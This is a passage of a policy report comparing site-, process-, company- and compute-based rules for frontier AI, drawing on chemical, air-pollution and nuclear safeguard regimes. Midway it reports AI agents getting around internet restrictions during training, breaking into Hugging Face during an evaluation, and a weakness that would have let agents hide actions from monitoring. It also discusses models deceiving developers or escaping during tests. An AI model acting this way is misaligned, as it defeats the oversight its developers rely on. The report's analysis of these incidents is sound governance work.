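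The court didn't settle how indirect a connection can be. The commission that had reviewed the citations accepted an "indirect, physical link" through the pipeline, and the court treated the owner's challenge to that finding as waived because the owner didn't raise it in its opening brief.

Judge Bacharach, dissenting, thought the sentence about interconnected vessels was meant for adding up quantities. The explanation OSHA published with the rule refers to vessels "containing" a hazardous chemical, and OSHA's representative had testified that a vessel would need to contain one. Bacharach accepted that a boiler without chemicals could be covered if it was used in the hazardous activity, but the commission hadn't relied on that ground. A test based on use would be narrower than one based on pipe connections, and harder to apply, because an inspector can see a pipe but has to find out what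 each piece of equipment is for.

Safety+Health's *Process safety management* argues that the ruling confirmed how OSHA had always enforced the rule, but some consultants say it expanded coverage.

The case also separated the refinery from its owner. Repeat violations carry higher penalties, and the refinery had earlier violations, but CVR Energy had bought the business in December 2011. The Tenth Circuit agreed with the commission that the new owner was not the same employer, even though the products, jobs and working conditions hadn't changed. The deciding factor was that the new parent's executives had taken over safety policy. If Ostrand sold its campus, a regulator would likewise have to decide whether the record of past violations went with the buildings or stayed with the seller.

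### The environmental rule has two units

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own chemical-accident rule, 40 CFR 68, meant to protect the public and the environment around a plant. The rule defines a process much as OSHA's does, so the Wynnewood decision has implications for both, according to *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Interpretations on Scope of PSM Standard*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. EPA's rule also uses a larger unit, the "stationary source". This is a group of buildings, equipment and activities in the same industrial group, on one or more contiguous properties and under common control, from which an accidental release could occur.

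A process is a "covered process" if it contains more than the threshold quantity of a regulated substance, so the owner measures quantities separately for each process. The level of precaution also depends on the process, but the owner files a single risk management plan for the whole stationary source. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, gives the example of vessels that each exceed the threshold but stand too far apart to be involved in a single release. These vessels count as separate processes, but they go into one plan if they belong to the same stationary source.

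Under the same definition, a pipeline or railway right-of-way doesn't by itself make two properties contiguous. A similar sentence about data cables would remove most of the uncertainty in S. 4214's phrase "otherwise connected sites".

### Does "adjacent" mean near or connected?

A plant is generally a "major source" under the Clean Air Act if its potential emissions reach the permit threshold of 100 tons a year. Potential emissions are calculated at full capacity, unless an enforceable limit restricts the plant's operation. Executive Order 14110 also measured computing clusters by their maximum capacity, but owners could not stay under its threshold by accepting a limit on use.

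A company could avoid the 100-ton threshold by treating one plant as several small ones. EPA therefore adds activities together if they are under common control, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and belong to the same major industrial group, which EPA identifies by the first two digits of a standard industry code.

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Rosebush, Michigan, that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Pipelines connected it to about 100 wells, which were spread over roughly 43 square miles and lay between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant. Summit owned the pipelines but not the land between the sites. The plant's potential emissions were just under the limit of 100 tons a year, and adding the sulphur dioxide from any single well would have pushed the total over it. EPA decided that the plant and wells were one source because they worked together to make one product.

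In *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012), a divided Sixth Circuit overturned that decision. Judge Suhrheinrich's opinion held that "adjacent" refers only to physical nearness. EPA had argued that whether a distance counts as near depends on the purpose, since a mile is close for a driver but not for someone throwing a softball. The court replied that the purpose of two activities has no effect on how far apart they are. It set no maximum distance and sent the case back to EPA to decide whether the sites were near enough in the ordinary sense.

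EPA had used its broader test for decades. Suhrheinrich lists letters in which EPA treated a brewery and a plot of land six miles away as one source, and didn't rule out the same result for a mine and a plant 35 to 40 miles apart that were connected by a pipeline. The test could also work in a company's favour, as when EPA treated two gas terminals 0.9 miles apart as separate because their operations were unrelated.

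The two campuses 50 km (about 31 miles) apart in the earlier example could be a single source under the broader test when they train one model together, but almost certainly not under the court's test. The court's test is more predictable, but it lets a company avoid a threshold by splitting one operation across distant sites. That would be easier for Ostrand than for a gas company, because sending data long distances costs less than moving most industrial materials.

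### What EPA did next

In December 2012, EPA adopted a policy of following the decision only in the states the Sixth Circuit covers. Another federal appeals court struck down that policy in 2014 because EPA's own regulations required the same standards nationwide.

EPA then wrote a rule specifically for the oil and gas industry. *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2015) proposed two options for deciding when properties are adjacent. Under the final 2016 rule, sites count as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment.

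EPA adopted the court's reading for all other industries. Idsal (2019), then acting head of EPA's air office, told regional offices to consider only physical proximity in the memorandum *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*. Idsal notes that EPA considered and rejected a test of functional connection in 1980 because it would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses". The memorandum doesn't bind states that run their own approved permit programmes, so the same layout could be one source in one state and two in another. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* describes the guidance as still in effect.

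The three conditions are now at issue for data centres. On 22 July 2026, three environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue the developers of two campuses in San Antonio, Texas. The projects include two gas-fired power plants and 151 backup diesel generators. According to WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), the groups allege that the developers split the projects among several permits for minor sources when they needed a permit for a major one. One of the groups, the Environmental Integrity Project, claims in *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant* that the projects could release thousands of tons of pollutants. Texas Public Radio (2026) notes that the notice is a required first step and doesn't establish a violation. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

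Proximity may be the easiest condition to show in that dispute. A data centre and a power plant normally have different industry codes, but under EPA's 1980 explanation of its rules, a supporting facility can share the main facility's code. Common control may be harder to show, because the notice names two companies, Vantage Data Centers and VoltaGrid.

EPA's index of past decisions includes several disputes about common control. In one, Eastman Chemical asked EPA to reconsider earlier findings under the 2018 "Meadowbrook letter", which defines control as the power to dictate decisions that affect whether air-pollution rules apply or whether a company complies with them. The Wynnewood court likewise gave most weight to who set safety policy. For a joint venture between Ostrand and a chip manufacturer, asking who controls such decisions would be more useful than counting shares. A regulator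 could find out which parent can stop a training run or change the security of the weights.

### Plant site, plant and unit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary chemical factories because some of their products can be turned into weapons. It defines three levels. A "unit" is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A "plant" is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building containing one or more units. A "plant site" is a local group of one or more plants under one operational control, together with shared infrastructure such as offices, warehouses and research laboratories.

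The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its thresholds to individual plants, but a declaration covers the whole plant site. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks that can also be made into mustard gas. A country must declare a site if at least one plant there produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne of it in a year, and must give details of each plant that passed that limit. Routine inspections start at ten tonnes. Two plants on the same site that each handle 0.9 tonnes a year don't pass the declaration limit.

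For many less dangerous organic chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention adds up production across the whole plant site, rather than counting each plant separately, and requires a declaration above 200 tonnes. A company can more easily avoid a threshold for each plant by splitting production between plants, but a total for the site covers more places that pose little danger.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concentrate on the declared plants. They can ask to see other parts of the plant site to clear up an ambiguity, and the factory may then protect confidential information, for example by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go. In a separate procedure, called a challenge inspection, one country can request an inspection of any declared or undeclared facility or location in another country.

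At Ostrand, the campus would be the plant site, each data hall would be a plant, and the machines working on one job would be a unit. The plant site would include offices on the campus. If Ostrand's headquarters were elsewhere, the plant site would exclude it and the people there who decide what to train.

### Facility, site and location outside facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to verify that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement, a "facility" is a reactor, one of several kinds of nuclear plant, a separate storage installation, or any other location that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. A place that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less, such as a hospital or university laboratory, is a "location outside facilities".

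An effective kilogram adjusts weight for how useful the material is in a weapon. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the formula is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

so it takes 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4% to make one effective kilogram. The figure for natural uranium is ten tonnes. The MIRI draft treaty uses the same idea when it converts different chips into H100 equivalents.

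Countries give the IAEA design information for each facility. They report their nuclear material by "material balance area", a zone where operators can measure all the material that enters, leaves or remains. During routine visits, inspectors normally go only to agreed strategic points within a facility.

Those limits proved too narrow in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while undeclared weapons work went on elsewhere at the centre. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997, therefore gave inspectors access to a larger unit, the "site". The country draws the site's boundary around a facility, but must include nearby installations that provide essential services. It describes every building on the site, and inspectors can visit any place there. Inspectors already on the site for another inspection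 usually need to give only two hours' notice.

The Additional Protocol also covers some activities wherever they happen. A country must declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material and takes place far from any reactor. The MIRI draft's limits on AI research likewise apply wherever people work.

### Four choices for a drafter

| Rule | Level at which the quantity counts | What the company or country reports on | Where inspectors can go |
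|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA chemical rule | Process | No routine report; records for each process | The workplace, with a warrant if the owner refuses |
| EPA accident rule | Process | Stationary source, in one plan | Stationary source |
| Air-pollution permits | All activities that form one source | The whole source | The whole source |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, for thiodiglycol | Plant | Plant site, with details of each relevant plant | Declared plants; other parts of the site to clear up ambiguities |
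| Nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Facility or location outside facilities | Facility design, material in each balance area, buildings on the site | Strategic points routinely; any place on the site if needed |

The first choice is how to set the quantity threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a low threshold for declarations and one ten times higher for routine inspections. An AI rule could likewise require a short report on Ostrand's 8,000-chip research cluster and reserve inspections for its 100,000-chip campus. That would give officials a list of medium-sized clusters without requiring them to inspect every one.

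An interconnection test prevents companies from dividing one operation into small parts. The test in *Wynnewood* works for refineries because pipes are expensive and few. Almost every computer is connected to others, so the same test for AI would cover the office laptops at Ostrand's headquarters and arguably much of the internet. An AI rule would need to specify a minimum network speed, as the executive order did, or shared work on the same model. The broad test would suit a duty to protect weights better than it would suit adding up computing power, though, because an attacker could use a laptop to reach the cluster even over a slow connection.

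The common-control test mainly determines whose operations are grouped together. It can work badly when specialised companies share one operation, as the San Antonio dispute may show. Ostrand's research cluster would raise the same problem, because it is in someone else's building, if the duty concerned the power supply or door locks.

Nested levels let a drafter apply each duty to a suitable unit. The owner could register the site, report the speed of each cluster and keep records for each training run. Inspectors could start with the cluster and gain access to the rest of the site if the records didn't match what they saw. But every level needs its own definition, and a company can dispute each one.

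### Where the comparison with AI works

Belfield (2024) thinks the nuclear model fits AI quite well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and check that countries' own AI rules are working. Countries without a certified system of rules would be unable to import advanced chips.

The case depends on AI's physical requirements. Training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, and Belfield expects that regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies. The AI supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each controlled good with both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

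Chips do resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. An inspector can count them, and a chip that leaves one building is no longer there. The IAEA's basic calculation would therefore work for them:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If Ostrand's campus started with 100,000 chips, received 5,000 and sent away 2,000, it should have 103,000. If an inspector finds 102,000, then 1,000 are missing. Belfield proposes a chip registry and random audits, which would supply these figures.

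It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send random chips a cryptographic challenge that they must answer within a set time. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy, possibly with an undeclared training run, but doesn't reveal what it is computing. The test could help confirm that a supposedly idle cluster is idle, but it would be much less useful at Ostrand's cloud regions, where the chips are normally busy.

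Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three parts: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain technically feasible even if the compute needed for a violation falls. As a last resort, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the compute needed falls, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and specialised AI chips, and they leave open whether ordinary graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement.

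### Where the comparison fails

The IAEA's calculation doesn't work for model weights, because someone can copy Ostrand's weights without changing the original file, whereas stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves 25 kg less in the store.

Copying is also fast: a 10 Gbit/s connection can transfer the 1,000 GB of weights in the earlier example in a little over 13 minutes. Under the IAEA's two-hour notice, a company would have time to copy the file elsewhere and delete the original before the inspector arrived. The IAEA can work more slowly with plutonium because turning it into a weapon takes time, whereas a stolen model could be in use the same day. It aims to detect, within about a month, the diversion of enough separated plutonium for one weapon. Ostrand's campus can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so inspectors visiting monthly could miss nearly all of a training run of that size.

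A site can make model weights a little harder to move by limiting its outgoing traffic. At 1 Mbit/s, sending a 1,000 GB copy of the weights would take about 93 days. That limit might be practical at the campus, which has little reason to send out large files while a model is training, but it wouldn't be at the cloud regions. If the model gives 500 million answers a day of 1,000 tokens each, and a token takes about four bytes, the regions send out about 2,000 GB of text every day. A copy of the weights would be only half that size, so a thief could hide it in the normal traffic.

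A training job can move too. Ostrand could pause a run at the campus, copy the latest checkpoint to another data centre and continue there. A refinery can't move a half-finished chemical reaction this way. But the training job still needs computers to run on, and the alternatives may be much slower. The research cluster would take about a year to do what the campus does in a month. Rules about places can therefore constrain a large training run more effectively than a finished model, which needs only two of the campus's 12,500 servers.

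Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, if electricity for huge data centres proved hard to concentrate, or if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly. Distributed training has already improved to some extent, and developers now train single models across several data centres. This weakens the case for basing controls on a single site, though a group of large data centres is still much easier to find than a copied file.

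The older rules also draw boundaries around places because the harm they address starts there. An explosion injures people nearby, which is why OSHA's definition includes separate tanks that could be involved in the same release. A data centre's noise and diesel fumes also affect its neighbours. But a cyberattack by a model can harm a company on another continent, so the distance between two data halls is a very poor guide to how dangerous the model running in them is.

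## Should the rules follow the site, the process or the company?

A data centre may be the easiest part of a laboratory to regulate, even though its location doesn't show how dangerous its models are. Site-based rules cover a bounded place and what is in it. Process-based rules cover an activity, such as training or internal use, wherever it happens. Entity-based rules cover a company because of a feature such as its spending on AI. Most laws mix these approaches.

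### The case for the site

Large AI data centres are few, visible and hard to move. Ostrand couldn't relocate a 140 MW campus as easily as it could rename a training run. A regulator can learn about such a campus from a building permit, the electricity company or a satellite photograph, without asking Ostrand.

The best argument for a site rule is that the company doesn't decide whether it applies. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies make that decision. They cite an earlier AI policy in New York that led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies publish nothing and outsiders can't tell whether they had to. An outside check on training compute may also require monitoring the machines, so a compute rule may need evidence from a site even if the rule doesn't mention one.

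A power meter at Ostrand's campus would help check the company's reports. The 29-day run that takes a model to 10^26 FLOP would use up to about 97,000 MWh of electricity. The meter couldn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, but Ostrand would struggle to explain a reading that high if it had reported an idle month.

The main objection to a site rule is that dangerous work also happens in small or rented places. Ostrand's research cluster draws only 11 MW, yet it could train a model past the European threshold in a little over five weeks. Two servers are enough to run a finished model. A power limit low enough to include the research cluster would also include more ordinary computing. The drafter could exclude weather forecasters and banks based on what their machines do, but the regulator would then depend on the operator's account, which a site rule was supposed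 to make unnecessary.

The hardware needed for a given amount of computing power also keeps shrinking. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, finds that one rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips has about the same computing power as a building-sized US government supercomputer from 2022. This probably overstates the rack's power, because makers usually quote AI chips' speed in less precise number formats than supercomputers use, but the trend is real. The essay also suggests that universities could eventually pool their clusters to train a model together, in which case no single site would need to be large.

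A site rule suits duties about things that stay in place. An official can count the chips at the campus, check who has keys to the halls and confirm that somebody can cut the power. The rule is much less useful for a file of model weights, and useless for a training technique that an employee remembers.

### The case for the process

Supporters of process-based rules focus on the stages at which something can go wrong, whatever the size of the building. A model may learn to deceive its developer during training, break out during a test, or damage the company's systems when staff use it. A thief may copy the weights from wherever the company stores them.

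Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer company-based rules, but part of their argument supports this position. They point out that users usually can't detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and may themselves be the victims. A law that regulates only the use of AI therefore puts the duty on people who can do little about the problem.

OpenAI's recent pauses show how a developer divides its work in an emergency. In September 2026, one of its agents got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". The announcement named activities and a class of models but no building or cluster.

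At Ostrand, a pause on those terms would stop the newest model's training at the campus and any experiment on the research cluster that let the model use tools. The same machines could still run older models. Closing the campus, by contrast, would stop harmless jobs there, while researchers could carry on with the risky model at the research cluster.

OpenAI limited an earlier pause to its research clusters, but within them it sorted jobs by what they could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company stopped running frontier models in those clusters on any job that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

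OpenAI has also asked for a law of this type. Its *Pacing our model development* calls for amending California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This could take substantial computing power, since OpenAI estimates that its own new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the inference being monitored. At that rate, if Ostrand's research cluster only ran a model with tools, monitoring it would take the equivalent of 1,600 more chips.

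### Who decides what counts as training?

Process-based rules depend heavily on the developer's own descriptions and records. When OpenAI announced its pause in September, for example, outsiders couldn't tell which models were "most capable" or how broadly the company defined tool use. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The word "internal" suggests that customers kept using the models throughout, but the September announcement didn't limit the pause to internal use.

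This vagueness did little harm in a voluntary pause, because OpenAI's managers could tell their own staff what they meant. A law with the same wording would cause disputes. The question will come up again, since OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" in the future, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

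A developer's published policies can also leave activities out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its risk-assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI issued the framework in May 2026, less than two months before an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in during an internal evaluation. It is unclear whether that evaluation was one of the "cases". However, OpenAI (2026) notes that a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, contains internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

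Even an honest company's records may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The reviewers found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. An official who relied on the monitoring logs alone could not have noticed any actions hidden this way.

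Companies can also relabel what they do. Suppose a law puts duties on training but exempts evaluation. Ostrand has its new model attempt 10,000 programming tasks, scores the answers and calls the exercise an evaluation. A month later, it trains the model on the best answers. The exercise was an evaluation when Ostrand ran it, but it also became the first half of a training method.

A broad definition prevents some relabelling but may cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 on the use of AI in important decisions about people. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed a written impact assessment, because the website's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. A court might have read the bill more narrowly, but a business that skipped the assessment would have risked a ruling against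 it.

Rules can usefully define an activity by what the model can reach. OpenAI's July test was whether a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. An engineer can check those permissions before a job starts, and they stay the same whether the job is training, evaluation or research. The regulator would still have to know which companies should keep records of these permissions.

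### The case for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law identify those companies directly. Their sample statutory wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. "Covered" research means work on models trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human or better. The wording is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

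The main comparison is with banking. A failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. Once a medicine has left the factory, the manufacturer usually can't make it more dangerous, so regulators mostly approve individual medicines. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since drug regulators also inspect factories. But a widely used AI model does resemble the bank's product, because its safety depends on whether the developer keeps finding and blocking new attacks, such as hidden instructions on a web page that cause the model to reveal a user's private information.

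The paper's most persuasive examples are risks that don't come from any particular model:

- A developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own models.
- A developer fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages the systems that keep its work safe.
- A developer quietly abolishes an internal check that existed to prevent such failures.

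At Ostrand, the secret might be a technique that fits on a few pages and halves the compute needed to train a model. A thief with those pages could match the campus's results with 50,000 chips. The thief could steal them from headquarters, which has no large cluster, and wouldn't need to access any model weights.

Other risks arise from combinations. A company may have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe by itself, but assessing them separately could miss what they can do together. The same problem arises with hundreds of small models working together, since each may be far below any compute threshold. It also arises with a model used to trade on financial markets, because the danger may depend on the company's other software and its trading strategy.

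A company-based rule could also avoid arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers might report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or deploying. A decision likely to bring a large gain in capability would require an extra report. Officials and companies would still disagree about what is "major", but that disagreement would at least be about risk.

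They also expect the trigger to need less updating, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and legislators without technical training can follow it. The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be. They could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo, and the two authors say they may disagree about the details.

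### Spending is also hard to count

A company might try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to handle this. Labour law, for instance, allows several companies to be treated as one integrated enterprise, and banking law has a test for common control. They add that so few firms are at the frontier that any such attempt would be obvious. That is probably right for a firm like Ostrand. Still, their sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity", and adding affiliates to the text would be safer than relying on a judge to include them.

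A company might stay under the limit by spreading the cost of a large chip purchase over several years. At the price Scher and colleagues used, $500,000 for 16 H100s, the campus's chips would cost about $3.1 billion. Suppose a smaller company bought the same chips and spent $300 million a year on everything else. It would be well above the limit in the year of the purchase if the whole cost counted then. If it could spread the cost over five years, as accountants often do with equipment, its annual total would be about $925 million and the rule would never apply.

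The FRONTIER Act handles this better than the sample clause. Under the U.S. House text, spending counts when the company pays or incurs it, however the accounts treat it. But the spending must be for developing, training or otherwise working on AI, and many chips also serve customers. A company would need records of how it used its chips to decide what share of the $3.1 billion to count. Entity-based rules therefore still have the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan find in compute thresholds, though an auditor would probably find invoices easier to check than FLOP.

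Ball's 2024 essay also argued against compute thresholds by comparing them with thresholds based on a bank's assets. Banks generally want to grow, so an asset threshold becomes easier to cross over time, whereas compute is a cost that developers always want to reduce. The same argument can be made against his later proposal, because research spending is also a cost. The best reply is that leading developers tend to reinvest what they save, so their total spending keeps rising even as each experiment gets cheaper. But their total compute has kept rising too, so this reply gives little reason to prefer one measure over the other.

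### Small companies and very large ones

A company can train a frontier model for less than $1 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A company could do four such runs in a year for $560 million, spend another $300 million on staff and everything else, and remain outside the sample clause. California's compute threshold would cover the company from its first run.

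In June 2025, a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan published, Bommasani and colleagues used the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. They therefore advise against the usual measures of company size, at least where these ignore the AI industry's particular features. A test based on AI research spending avoids part of this criticism because it would include a laboratory with few employees and an enormous computing bill, but it would still leave out a firm that needed less money.

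Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based regulation might cover too few companies if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think it would still be necessary, since the most advanced developers would have risks of their own. They admit that they don't have a very good answer for the other developers, but they suggest a second company-based scheme if the number of firms is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if it isn't. In their view, strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

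A company-based rule may also cover too much, including parts of a business that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this for big, established companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because a measure of the whole company can't separate the AI work from the rest. The sample clause counts only research on general-purpose models, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If the manufacturer with $40 billion in sales from the earlier example spent $1.1 billion on such research, the manufacturer itself would be the covered developer. A badly drafted duty to vet staff for insider threats could then apply to every worker on its assembly lines. A sensible limit would be to vet only people who can reach the weights, the training code or the systems that control them. That limit is based on process, even though the rule covers the company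 because of its spending.

### The defence of compute

In October 2024, after California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended such thresholds as the lightest form of regulation available. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, from capabilities that no model has yet but the next generation may have. Those capabilities will probably appear first in models trained with more compute than any before them. The article proposes that developers test every model above a threshold, and that the government impose restrictions only if the tests find something. If a whole generation proves safe, the threshold can rise.

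Critics usually suggest measuring dangerous capabilities directly instead. Transformer objects that this would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no risk, and that many start-ups couldn't afford them. The article also argues that two other possible measures, the money spent on a model and its number of users, are even less closely related to performance than training compute is.

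The article's answer on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which benefit from extra inference, was weaker. Transformer suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference too, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, and conceded that this was "a bit of a fudge". Two years later, gains from post-training and extra inference are central to AI development, so the rules would have to rely much more on such workarounds.

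Ball's 2024 essay described a dilemma in setting the compute threshold. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which in his view already took safety seriously. If it stays at 10^26 FLOP, it eventually covers much of the industry. Like a rising threshold, the company-based proposal of 2025 would cover only the largest developers, on the grounds that the public and the government need to know what those companies are finding. The break-in at Hugging Face has made it harder to defend Ball's claim that the largest companies already took safety seriously, because the company responsible was one of them and did extensive testing.

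A compute threshold is better than a spending test at covering a small company that does a very large training run. Neither covers a small company that makes a dangerous model with little compute or money, for instance by distilling a larger one. Only a rule based on capability, or on an activity such as holding dangerous weights, would cover that company, and officials would first have to find out that the company exists.

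### Matching the threshold to the purpose

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the law's purpose. If the purpose is to protect start-ups, an exemption based on headcount or revenue makes sense. US labour law, for example, uses annual revenue of $500,000 to help decide which businesses must keep certain records. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, tests of dangerous capabilities are a better basis. If the concern is large-scale disruption, the law can count users, as the EU does in placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

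By the same reasoning, a law meant to prevent the theft of model weights should apply to any company that holds them, regardless of how much it spends or where its servers are.

Practical limits may then force a compromise. Test results fit the purpose of a safety law well, but Bommasani and colleagues question which tests are trustworthy enough. Developers of open models may not know how people use them. The California report therefore advises against relying on training compute alone and suggests using it as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. It also recommends that officials be able to change the threshold or replace the measure altogether. The EU's AI Act has some of this flexibility. Officials can consider other criteria, such as a model's test results or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models that the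 compute threshold misses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that thresholds based on test results give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Transformer's two stages would largely solve this. Compute would determine who has to test, so a company couldn't avoid the law by not testing, and the results would determine what happens next.

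### Hybrids and the FRONTIER Act

Transformer's proposal is a hybrid, in which one fact triggers the rule and another limits the duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a different hybrid, in which a single model above 10^26 FLOP, or with at least $100 million in training compute, would bring its developer under the law, and the duties would then apply to the developer's risky activities in general. They think this could be a sensible step towards a fully company-based law, although it would keep some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

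The FRONTIER Act is close to that design, since compute alone brings a developer into its lowest tier. Only the upper two tiers fit Representative Franklin's description of the bill as "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments", which appeared in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

The bill's duties cover different things. The public report covers a model, the quarterly summary covers an activity (internal use), and the yearly audit covers the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff enough authority to carry out its safety framework. The bill also divides regulation between the federal government and the states by activity. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, but couldn't add their own duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits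 or incident reports.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's three examples are a good test of how far the bill goes beyond models.

It works best in the case of the abolished safeguard. A large developer's framework must include its internal governance practices, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a justification for any significant change to the framework. Ostrand therefore couldn't lawfully remove a safeguard described in its framework without disclosing the change.

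The rules only partly cover insider sabotage. Unauthorised changes to a frontier model's weights count as a critical safety incident, which every frontier developer must report. Sabotage of the monitoring software might not count until it led to a loss of control or harm. At a very large developer, a licensed assessor would review the monitoring and might find the damage sooner.

The bill mostly doesn't cover the theft of a training technique. The cybersecurity part of the framework and the incident category for theft both concern model weights. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to what a developer does with its own frontier models, so it wouldn't naturally include a foreign government's later use of a stolen technique. Adding training methods to the cybersecurity clause would close most of this gap, but officials would have to avoid describing the methods precisely enough to reveal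 them.

The bill makes almost no use of sites. A large developer's registration must list its principal place of business and every office it maintains in the United States, but not its data centres. Ostrand would have to list its headquarters but could leave out the campus. Requiring it to list each large cluster, owned or rented, would be a small burden and would let officials know where to check its claims about training.

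Drafters of hybrid rules also have to choose whether to join the tests with "and" or "or". Suppose one company trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and spends $900 million a year, while another spends $2 billion but trains its largest model with only 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A law that requires both 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion in spending covers neither company, but a law that requires either one covers both. Adding tests with "and" gives companies more ways to avoid coverage, whereas "or" brings in companies that may pose little risk. The FRONTIER Act uses "and" for its upper tiers, so a laboratory with huge spending but no sales stays in the lowest tier.

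### Ostrand under four rules

We can compare the methods by applying a simple version of each to Ostrand's six parts. Ostrand spent about $4 billion on AI development last year.

- The site rule covers any site where one operator has more than 20 MW of computing.
- The process rule covers anyone who trains, tests, internally uses or stores a model above 10^26 FLOP.
- The entity rule covers the frontier AI work of any company that spent more than $1 billion on such work last year, including companies it controls.
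- The compute rule covers any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but only for its work on models of that size.

| Part | Site rule | Process rule | Entity rule | Compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | No | When staff use the model or keep a copy | Yes | For work on frontier models |
| Campus | Yes | While it trains or stores the model | Yes | For work on frontier models |
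| Research cluster | No | While it runs or stores the model | Yes | For work on frontier models |
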